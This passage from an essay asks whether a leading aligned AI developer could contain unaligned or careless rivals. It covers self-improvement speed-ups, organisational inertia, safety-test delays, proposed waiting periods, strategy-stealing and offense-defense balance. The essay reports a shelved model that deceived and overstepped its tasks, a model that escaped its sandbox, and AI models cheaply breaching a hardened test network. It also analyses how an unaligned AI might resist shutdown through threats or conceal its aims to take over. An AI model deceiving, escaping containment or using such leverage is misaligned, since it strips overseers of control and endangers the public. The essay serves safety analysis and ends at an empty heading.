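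A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile. AI may have begun contributing more during those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements rather than a general remark in an interview.

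If Anthropic had doubled its speed while DeepMind kept its old pace, Anthropic's lead should have grown by about a year over twelve months. But DeepMind's released models were only weeks behind Anthropic's in October. DeepMind may have made up the difference with chips, Anthropic's internal models may be further ahead than its products, or DeepMind may get more help from AI than its October figures suggest.

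### Whether followers get the same boost

A follower may not need its own self-improvement loop. Suppose the leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh, and the seventh to build an eighth. A follower that can buy, download or steal the eighth can start work on a ninth without first building the sixth and seventh. The leader's self-improvement would then speed up the follower's research as well.

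The size of that effect depends on what the leader sells. The leader can keep its best model for its own research and release a weaker one, or limit how much work each customer can give its models. A follower that relies on open-weight models gets even less help, since those lag behind the products on sale.

Chips could hold a follower back even if it had the same model as the leader. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and the same number of human researchers, and that labour and experiments matter equally. While people do the research, the follower's effort is √(1 × 0.1), or about 32% of the leader's. Once AI does the research, the follower also has only a tenth as many researchers, because they run on chips, and its effort falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%. A shortage of chips therefore slows the follower more after automation, and downloading the leader's model would not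 let a small laboratory match the leader's pace.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's loose figure that AI companies use their models with around 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. Unlike the public, other leading developers have their own large data centres and nearly equal models, so they should get a similar boost within weeks or months of the leader.

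This greatly affects RAND's feedback term. The calculation behind the 0.5 maximum assumes that only the leader automates its research and that a quarter of its speed-up survives imitation. If only a twentieth survived, the same formula would give about 0.1. Replacing Sytsma's fourfold speed-up with Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's software progress is two to three times as fast gives 0.18 to 0.35 if a quarter survives and 0.04 to 0.07 if a twentieth does. Ordinary leakage of ideas could easily cancel values in the last range. So the feedback loop might help the leader against a poorly equipped follower but make little difference against another large AI company.

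The incumbency argument also has to cover followers that do no research and just download open-weight models. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace of progress, and open-weight models trail the leader by four months. Anyone could download a model with that capability in 28 months. If the leader doubles its pace and the lag stays at four months, the wait falls to 16 months, and everyone else has a year less to prepare.

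## Organisations that decide at human speed and at machine speed

Faster research keeps a developer ahead only if its organisation can act on the results. Many past leaders had the money and inventions to stay ahead but lost their lead because of how they made decisions. If AI takes over much of that decision-making, an AI leader might avoid their mistakes. But a leader that wants its systems to be safe also has to stop and check its work, which a careless rival may not do.

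### Why leaders fall behind from within

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist can have less to gain from an invention than a newcomer. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from a product, and a better product would replace it and earn $150 million. The firm would gain only $50 million a year by developing the better product, because it would lose its old sales. A newcomer would gain the full $150 million. If development costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer goes ahead.

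This reasoning holds only if the firm would keep its old profits by doing nothing. If it expects a newcomer to launch the better product and take all its customers, doing nothing earns it zero, so it has as much reason to invent as the newcomer does. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery developed this objection in 1982, arguing that a leader that sees a threat coming should respond to it.

In a 1990 study of firms that make machines for printing circuit patterns on chips, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained how a leading firm can examine a rival's product and fail to recognise the threat. Over time, a firm's knowledge of how the parts of its product fit together gets built into its teams, the questions they ask one another and the problems they notice. If a rival arranges the same parts differently, the older firm's engineers tend to judge the new machine by the old arrangement.

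Kasper Instruments was one of these firms. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the pattern against the chip material. A newer design, the proximity aligner, left a tiny gap between the two. Kasper sold machines that could work either way, but customers seldom got good results with the gap, and Kasper blamed the customers' methods. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner that worked well, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

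In their 1988 paper on first-mover advantages, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery called this kind of slowness "incumbent inertia". They gave three causes: money already sunk in equipment for the old product, reluctance to replace a profitable line, and an organisation that has become inflexible. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they also drew attention to costs of going first that researchers had largely dismissed, such as paying far more of the start-up costs than followers. Inertia can be sensible, since a firm may earn more by running an old factory until it wears out than by building a new one.

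Britain invented the modern aircraft carrier but lost its lead in using carriers, partly because of a reorganisation. In April 1918, five months before HMS *Argus* entered service, the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force. For most of the next two decades the navy ran the ships while the air force controlled the aircraft. The air force had little reason to put carrier aircraft ahead of its own bombers and fighters. The navy regained full control only in 1939. By then Japan and the United States had better carrier aircraft and more of them, while Britain's main torpedo bomber was a biplane, although these biplanes crippled the German battleship *Bismarck* in 1941. Tight budgets were also to blame for Britain's decline.

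### Which of these weaknesses AI would share

Arrow's problem comes from what the owners earn, so replacing the staff with AI does not remove it. An AI company that launches a better model loses sales of the old one, just as a razor company does. The loss is smaller, though, because the chips that ran the old model can usually run the new one, and customers can switch by changing a setting. Close rivals also threaten the old model's profits, so the leading developers have strong reasons to replace their own products. Those reasons would weaken if one company got far ahead, because its profits would be more secure and it would have less to gain from its next model.

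Reluctance could also come from the AI itself. A manager may stall a project that would eliminate the manager's job, and an unaligned system might stall if its owners told it to build a successor with different aims. An aligned system should not, but the owners could rely on that only if they knew their system was aligned.

The problem Henderson and Clark found is harder to judge. An organisation of AI systems would be much easier to reorganise, because its owners could rewrite every agent's instructions in an afternoon and no agent would have a career to protect. But Kasper's engineers failed because of what they paid attention to, and reorganising the company would not have changed that quickly. Copies of one AI system share its blind spots, and if a company has trained the AI systems that do its research on its own past work, they may judge an unfamiliar design much as Kasper's engineers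 judged Canon's.

An AI-run company would have much the same sunk investment as any other, including data centres laid out for a particular kind of chip and contracts for power and equipment that run for years. The cause of inertia that AI seems most likely to reduce is the time an organisation takes to study a problem, agree on a plan and carry it out.

### Twenty-four days for 15,000 pages

A recent mathematics project gives some idea of how fast AI teams can work. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language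 in which a computer can check every step. The work took 24 days, or about 625 pages a day, and produced around 43.1 million lines of code.

*AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026) reports that 15 people had previously spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one component of the classification. It also describes FormaTheoria, an AI system from a team at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, which formalised that theorem and three others between January and August 2026. On 3 September, when the article appeared, a member of the team said that a complete formalisation was still a very long way off, but Axiom released one 53 days later.

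These projects also give some evidence about whether AI would overlook what people overlook. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many minor errors. Han explains that mathematicians reading a paper often correct a wrong symbol or supply a missing condition without noticing, while FormaTheoria had to write out every definition and step. That is encouraging, but much of this thoroughness is due to Lean, which would have required the same of human authors.

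Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for speed because an agent using Lean can check almost at once whether a step is correct, without asking anyone or waiting for events in the world. A company has no similar way to check whether a product will sell, nor does a government have one to check whether a threat will deter an enemy. An organisation of AI systems could make such decisions very quickly and still have to wait months to find out whether they were right.

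Even in mathematics, some work has to wait for other work. FormaTheoria's proof of its final theorem involved 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependencies among them had 458 layers. Running independent tasks at the same time made the system 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another. With unlimited agents, this speedup would mean that about 24% of the work (1/4.2) had to happen in sequence. With fewer agents, the share would be lower.

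### The slowest required step

The same reasoning applies to anything with several required steps. Suppose that AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a process by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the steps happen one after another, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to an invented schedule for producing a new AI model, in which AI makes the research ten times as fast.

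| Step | Before | With research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Research and coding | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Installing new chips | 2 months | 2 months |
| Training run | 3 months | 3 months |
| Safety tests | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 12 months | 6.6 months |

Research is half of the original schedule, so making it ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast research would only bring the total down to six months. A company can do better by overlapping the steps, for example by installing chips while researchers are still working. But the process will still take at least as long as its longest unavoidable step, which here is the three-month training run.

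Many steps outside the computer take much longer than that. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres are quicker to build. The AI company xAI says it had one running in Memphis within 122 days in 2024, though it started with an empty factory building. Some experiments can't be sped up. A trial to test whether a vaccine still protects people after a year takes at least a year, however clever the scientists are.

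Law is slow for different reasons. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the first draft lacked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic has its own interest in what governments decide, but few people would dispute the comparison. Sytsma warns that the time available to respond to an AI leader may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle, and recommends preparing options in advance.

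AI can get around some of these delays. A better chip design may remove the need for an extra factory, and a simulation may replace some experiments. The remaining delays affect followers as well as the leader. They can protect a leader that started early, because even a rival with very capable AI has to build a data centre before using it.

But slow steps hinder a leader trying to contain dangerous AI more than they hinder the system it wants to contain. The leader needs laws, inspections and repairs to other people's computers. It also has to keep people in charge of its own AI, since acting quickly doesn't show that a system is aligned. If an AI system takes an hour to plan a response to an attack and officials take two days to approve it, the response takes 49 hours, while an unaligned system that needs nobody's approval can act after one. Officials could approve some responses in advance,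 such as disconnecting an infected computer, but they can't foresee every case, and the unforeseen ones are likely to be the most dangerous.

### What care costs

In September 2026, OpenAI gave a clear example of how care takes time when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

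The fault was closely tied to a trait customers want. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A less careful company might have sold the same model and advertised its persistence.

The decision came soon after a larger one. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it. A pause in training directly delays the next model, whereas shelving a release mainly loses the company customers and income, because it may still be able to learn from the model and use it internally.

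Safety tests delay a developer proportionally more when research speeds up and the tests don't. Suppose each new model takes six months of research and one month of safety tests. A developer that skips the tests takes six months and a careful one takes seven, which is 17% longer. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the tests still take a month, the careless developer needs 0.6 months per model and the careful one needs 1.6, which is 2.7 times as long, although it runs the same tests as before.

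AI could speed up the tests too. It can write thousands of test cases and read far more of a model's answers than people can. But a developer that relies on AI for safety tests has to trust that AI, and OpenAI found deception among the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer could use an older, weaker model that it trusts more, but that model may miss faults that a stronger one hides. Some faults also appear only after people have used a system for weeks. The tests will probably get faster, but not by as much as the research.

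Carelessness can also slow a developer down. A developer whose model breaks out of a test environment may have to pause its most advanced training, as OpenAI did in August, and one that releases a dangerous product may face lawsuits or a ban. So part of the time spent on safety would have been lost anyway. How much is hard to say, because a careless developer may be lucky enough to avoid these setbacks for several generations of models, and it only needs to avoid them until it overtakes the leader.

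### A wait of two or three months

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI can improve itself (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without people understanding what is happening.

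Amodei also described two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try out a 14-day wait after each model that advances the frontier. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

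Published estimates put open-weight models about three to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the method and the kind of task. The next table compares these delays with leads of that length. It assumes the worst case, in which the leader makes no progress during the delay while the follower continues to advance.

| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
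| 14 days | 15% | 7% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 20% |
| 60 days | 66% | 28% |
| 90 days | 99% | 42% |

A single 90-day wait would use up a three-month lead, and leading companies are often closer than that. By one measure, Google was about six weeks behind Anthropic in October, so even the shorter wait would let a rival that close take the lead.

Each wait should delay the leader by less than its full length, because the leader's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have doubled their pace, they do half as much work during a 90-day wait as they would have done with it, so the leader loses 45 days. This loss recurs with every generation, so a three-month lead would be gone after two generations and a seven-month lead during the fifth.

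Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a detailed model to estimate the total delay. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from wide distributions, but as a rough guide, a leader that waited alone with a three-month lead would have about a month of it left at the first milestone and would be up to two months behind by the second. With a seven-month lead, it would still be at least two months ahead at the second milestone.

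In the same model, the effects of Anthropic's voluntary steps appear small. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, which may explain most of the difference between this estimate and Amodei's view of the delay. Customers might still have to wait several extra weeks for the product.

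In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

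Amodei and Häggström each have a point, because 14 days per model is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race but very little time for learning how to control a new kind of system. The leads that companies now hold are too short to allow as much caution as many researchers think necessary.

### Rules that bind every developer

The leader shouldn't have to wait alone. If the leader and the follower both lose 45 days in each generation, the lead time doesn't change, and everyone outside the companies gets more time to prepare. This is why Amodei proposes his longer wait as legislation.

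The main companies at least say they want something like this. In September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the industry to put competition aside to deal with safety risks. By the end of November, the company had proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* as an agreement among AI laboratories, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

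A common rule has to cover followers as well as the leader. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A rule with the same wording would not affect a follower whose new model only equalled the leader's last one, so it would slow the leader and let everyone else catch up. A rule that applied above a fixed level of capability would avoid this, but regulators would have to raise the level from time to time, or the rule would eventually cover almost every developer.

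Someone would also have to check that companies observe the waiting period. Outsiders would usually notice a product release, but they can't see which model a company's researchers used to write a piece of code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has begun working with some. If a country required such evaluators, it could enforce a waiting period much more easily.

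China is the harder case. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

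These positions differ mostly over how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Domestic rules and a modest lead might be enough if it takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, no lead measured so far in AI is close to long enough. Even a treaty would be weakest against the followers that matter most to the incumbency argument, because they are too careless or too malicious to comply.

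### Whether an unsafe lead is worth keeping

Another reply is that a leader loses nothing of value by being careful, because a lead in unsafe AI isn't an advantage. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The incumbency argument assumes an aligned leader, and a company that skips its safety tests to stay ahead may become the danger it was supposed to contain.

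This is a strong reply to anyone who would drop safety work altogether. It is less helpful to a company deciding between one month of tests and six, because a careful leader may lose its place to someone worse. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that without thorough tests the leader's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the tests would reduce this to 4%. But they take so long that a careless follower has a 20% chance of getting ahead, and its system would then have a 25% chance of causing one. The total risk with the tests is about

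4% + (20% × 25%) = 9%,

which is slightly better than 10%. If the follower's chance of getting ahead were 30%, the total would be 11.5%, and the tests would do more harm than good.

Companies could use this reasoning to excuse almost any shortcut, since each will usually think its rivals are more careless. Amodei rejects one version of this reasoning, writing that Anthropic's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also admits a tension, because leading gives a company more influence over the industry's standards but also speeds everyone up.

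The calculation also assumes that a leader who stays ahead can stop the careless follower from causing a catastrophe. If the leader can't, the follower's 25% risk remains whether or not the leader stays ahead, and the leader does the world very little harm by giving up some of its lead to test its own system properly.

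## Whether greater resources still protect the leader

A leader that wants to stop a dangerous follower usually relies on having more money, chips and allies. This made sense against human rivals because both sides had similar abilities and needs. Cortés's men had to eat and sleep, and the Soviet leaders who wanted an atomic bomb also wanted to stay alive and have a country to govern. An unaligned AI system might differ in all these ways. It could copy itself onto any suitable computer, plan faster than people can, and pursue a goal that doesn't depend on people being alive.

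### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is an attempt to explain why resources might protect people even against such a rival. If unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group gained influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 parties would expect equal shares of the future, and the humans together would expect to keep 99%.

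The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has one that would gain it about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence it can later use for any purpose. If the AI finds its strategy by a clever search, people with equally good aligned AI can run a similar search, so despite the assumption's name, they don't have to spy on the AI or copy its moves.

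Christiano took the 99-group argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's games, players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the prize. To get this share, the coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and each team chooses its actions the way the opponents choose theirs. Since the rules treat everyone alike, each team expects as much as the opponents, who can therefore expect at most 1/*k* of the prize.

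Small majorities do worse. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize, or all five split it if everyone picks the same colour. Two players who agree to pick different colours are sure of at least half the prize between them, because one of them will be on the smaller side with at most one other person. So the other three can't be sure of more than half, even though they are 60% of the players. A reply to Taylor's post reports that the same can happen to coalitions of almost two-thirds of the players.

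A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number and only those who named the most popular one share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and leave the rest to guess. This is a problem for the incumbency argument because a company with the best AI model owns only a small fraction of the world's computers and money. The theorem's guarantee could apply only to a large majority of the world's resource holders, and only if they use their resources as well as their rival does.

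### Where the symmetry breaks

The proof requires that no player can shrink the prize and that every player has the same options. The larger side must also be able to work out what its opponents are doing. Taylor concedes that copying a strategy is hard when the right move depends on where a player is and what it already has. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail in the real world.

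He thinks the most important one is a failure to solve alignment. In that case, building a very capable AI is a good strategy for anyone who shares that AI's goals, and nobody else can use it. The incumbency argument assumes that the leader's AI is aligned.

Humans also want things other than long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of all resources invests everything in the future and humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment (1/(1 + 9.9)). Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. He doesn't expect it to make a large difference but says he isn't confident.

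Someone can also redirect an AI that does what a person wants by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves from manipulation by cutting off contact with one another, but few would accept that. Christiano also worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. He ranks this above the physical fragility of humans because it matters even before AI is very powerful.

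He is less worried about coordination. Several AI systems with simple, explicit goals might merge their efforts while human groups quarrel, but he thinks people can work together tolerably well when they all want flexible influence. The failure of the Baruch and Gromyko plans, when two governments could not agree on who should take the first risk, suggests he may be too hopeful.

One reader of Christiano's essay used chess to illustrate a further difficulty. A person playing a superhuman program may see that the program holds the better squares, but can respond only by letting another program choose every move. Aligned AI that waits for people to understand and approve its plans could be in the same position against a rival that acts without approval. Christiano answers that people need to grasp only the general point that their AI should gather whatever resources its rivals find useful.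 This may work for money and chips, whose value is obvious, but it works less well for an advantage that people would not recognise until too late.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same list.

### A rival that does not mind the damage

If one side would lose much less from destruction than the other, it has strategies that nobody else can copy. Christiano gives the example of a world in which 1% of the agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want to keep what they would be threatening to destroy. He has no strong view on how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal".

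Fearon's model of war, in which the side making a demand can ask for its chance of winning plus the damage war would do to its opponent, shows where the leverage comes from. Suppose an unaligned AI has a 1% chance of winning a conflict that would cost humanity 49% of everything at stake. Its best demand is

1% + 49% = 50%,

even though it would almost certainly lose the conflict. A human group that made this demand would probably be bluffing, since its own members would be among the dead. An AI that loses nothing when cities burn has less reason to back down. If it expects its owners to delete it anyway, a 1% chance of winning is better than none. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point about systems that expect a shutdown, and adds that an AI might also attack too early because it had overestimated its chances.

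The larger side can refuse all such demands as a matter of policy, so that the AI gains nothing by making them, but it has to be willing to suffer the damage if the AI isn't deterred. It can also reduce the damage a conflict would do. If better vaccines, backup power and food stores cut that damage from 49% to 4%, the AI's best demand falls from 50% to 5%.

Human rivals have used such threats too, and a small state with nuclear weapons gets far more attention than its economy alone would bring. So the difference between an unaligned AI and a ruthless government is partly one of degree. Christiano points out that machines also rely on complicated infrastructure, which may be as much of a liability as people's reliance on ecosystems. People currently run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. That should restrain a system that plans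 well, at least until robots can do the work.

Carelessness may matter as well as malice, because an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can take profitable risks that others avoid. Christiano thinks this is a smaller problem, because someone trying to cause extinction is much more likely to cause it than someone who risks it by accident. He adds that this is true of current technology and could change.

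### Why one opening can be enough

Even an attacker with ordinary human fears benefits if defence is harder than attack. A defender with 1,000 separate targets to protect, each with a 99.9% chance of holding out, has only a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of keeping them all. If each target's chance rises to 99.99%, the chance of keeping them all rises to 90%. Most successful break-ins cause limited harm, but a leader trying to contain dangerous AI has to worry about every target whose loss would be a catastrophe, including laboratories and power grids that belong to other people.

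The usual advice is to use several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that if an attacker can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, such as biological weapons, strong defences in all the others don't help. It calls this the single domain theorem. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attack today, although it describes its ratings as speculative.

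The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe to argue that computer attacks are easier when both sides spend little, and that higher spending may favour defence. In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 hidden weaknesses. The attacker and defender search independently and each find the same share, and the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker can use it.

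| Share of weaknesses each side finds | Weaknesses that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better AI on both sides therefore makes the defender's position worse at first and then better. But even in the last row, the attacker has a 63% chance of having found at least one weakness that the defender missed, the same as in the first row. Greater resources help the defender a lot. If the defender finds 99.9% of the weaknesses and the attacker finds 90%, the chance falls to about 9%. The model understates the defender's risk in one respect, because it leaves out the new weaknesses that programmers keep adding.

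The law also restrains defenders more than attackers. A private security company can protect its customers' computers but has few powers over anyone else's. Police usually have to wait until someone breaks a law on their own territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. An unaligned AI can break into computers, steal money and hire people with it. But defenders who obey the law get the cooperation of banks, telephone companies and governments, which an AI in hiding would lack.

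### A hardened network for $168

Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of what an attack now costs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

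The first AISI company network that a model beat, in April, was small and weakly defended. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the new network to last much longer. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try 1,000 such networks for $168,000. Training the model cost vastly more, but someone who steals or downloads a model doesn't pay for its training.

The test still made the attacker's job easier than it often is in practice. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI has said its earlier simulated networks also lacked defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. It is easier to keep an attack going for 15 hours when no security team is responding. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. But if open-weight models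 stay six or seven months behind in cyber capability, models this strong without effective safeguards could be available to anyone by mid-2027.

Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, solving 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. Still, the Elite result suggests that the best-protected systems withstood a model that had beaten AISI's network in every run it finished.

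Attackers outside the laboratory have so far used AI mostly for familiar methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This is worrying for a leader hoping to contain AI, because it means that many of the targets were vulnerable before AI arrived.

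Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, explains why defenders find it harder than attackers do to hand their work to AI. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but a defender can't easily tell whether a precaution has worked. Defenders also have to change systems that people are using. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's example of a repair that cuts off a company's remote access and so causes the disruption it was meant to prevent. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, so the program can try again at once, while a person has to weigh each risky defensive step and take responsibility for it.

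### What the larger side can do

Resources can still help a leader, which has several ways to use them before a dangerous rival appears. The first is to repair weaknesses early, which AI is already speeding up. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive says that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help defenders detect, investigate and respond to intrusions, and suggests that organisations that prepare now could retain an advantage.

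A lead gives the defender time to do this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AI systems using the second system's lag behind the first, the time needed to prepare an attack and the time needed to prepare a defence. In their main case, the first system attacks as soon as it can and wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag works against the defender, who starts late. In the incumbency argument the roles are reversed, because the aligned leader comes first and spends its lead on defence. It is ready in time if

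defence time < lead time + attack time.

If the leader is four months ahead and the follower needs one month to prepare an attack, the leader has five months to prepare its defence. Extra money and chips help to the extent that they shorten the defence time, and they do more to speed up finding weaknesses than to get slow organisations such as hospitals to install the repairs. Much also depends on whether the first system is aligned, because under the same two formulas an unaligned system's lead helps the attack instead of the defence.

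Controlling chips is a better-targeted use of resources. A rogue system with 1% of the world's AI chips can run only about 1% of the copies, however clever it is, and it can't easily build a chip factory in secret. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, so governments have a fair chance of finding them. These controls could stop an unaligned AI from training a stronger successor or running millions of copies, but they would do little to stop a single attack that needs $168 of computing.

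The larger side can also act together. Christiano remarks that a majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it. Countries and companies that agree on little else might agree to disconnect an AI that was attacking all of them. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further, claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, although it deliberately states its claims without caveats. A coalition has a good chance if the danger is visible and builds up slowly. It has much less chance against an AI that conceals its aims or strikes before officials can agree on a response. Its members also have to be willing to act, which the United States was not when it alone had the atomic bomb.

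Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that such measures would be enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad human-level ability or more.) Byrnes expects good systems to fail against bad ones in many scenarios, and thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem. In Byrnes's view, the remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or building massive defences. Recent progress in repairing software is some evidence against this pessimism, but it concerns computers, and the human immune system can't be repaired as quickly.

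### Capability or resources

If strategy-stealing works, the leader doesn't need the most capable AI, as long as it belongs to a side that holds most of the resources and has AI good enough to find the strategies a rival would find. Falling three months behind would then not be a disaster, and a company could use more of its lead for safety tests and waiting periods.

But quantity doesn't always make up for quality. A hundred average chess players who confer will still lose to a champion. If one unaligned system could invent a weapon that 99 slightly weaker systems could neither invent nor recognise, the larger side's resources would not protect it. Resources substitute better for skill in work that is easy to divide, such as searching millions of lines of code for mistakes. A leader therefore needs to stay close to the frontier in the few fields where one discovery could be decisive, and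 can rely more on quantity elsewhere.

Shares of resources can also change quickly. Suppose the unaligned side starts with 1% and doubles its resources every year, while everyone else takes two years to double theirs. The two sides will have equal resources after about 13 years, or about 13 months if the doubling times are one and two months. People could in principle copy whatever makes the AI's resources grow faster, but they may refuse because it would mean stealing, ignoring safety or building factories where people live.

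### Whether the leader can trust its own AI

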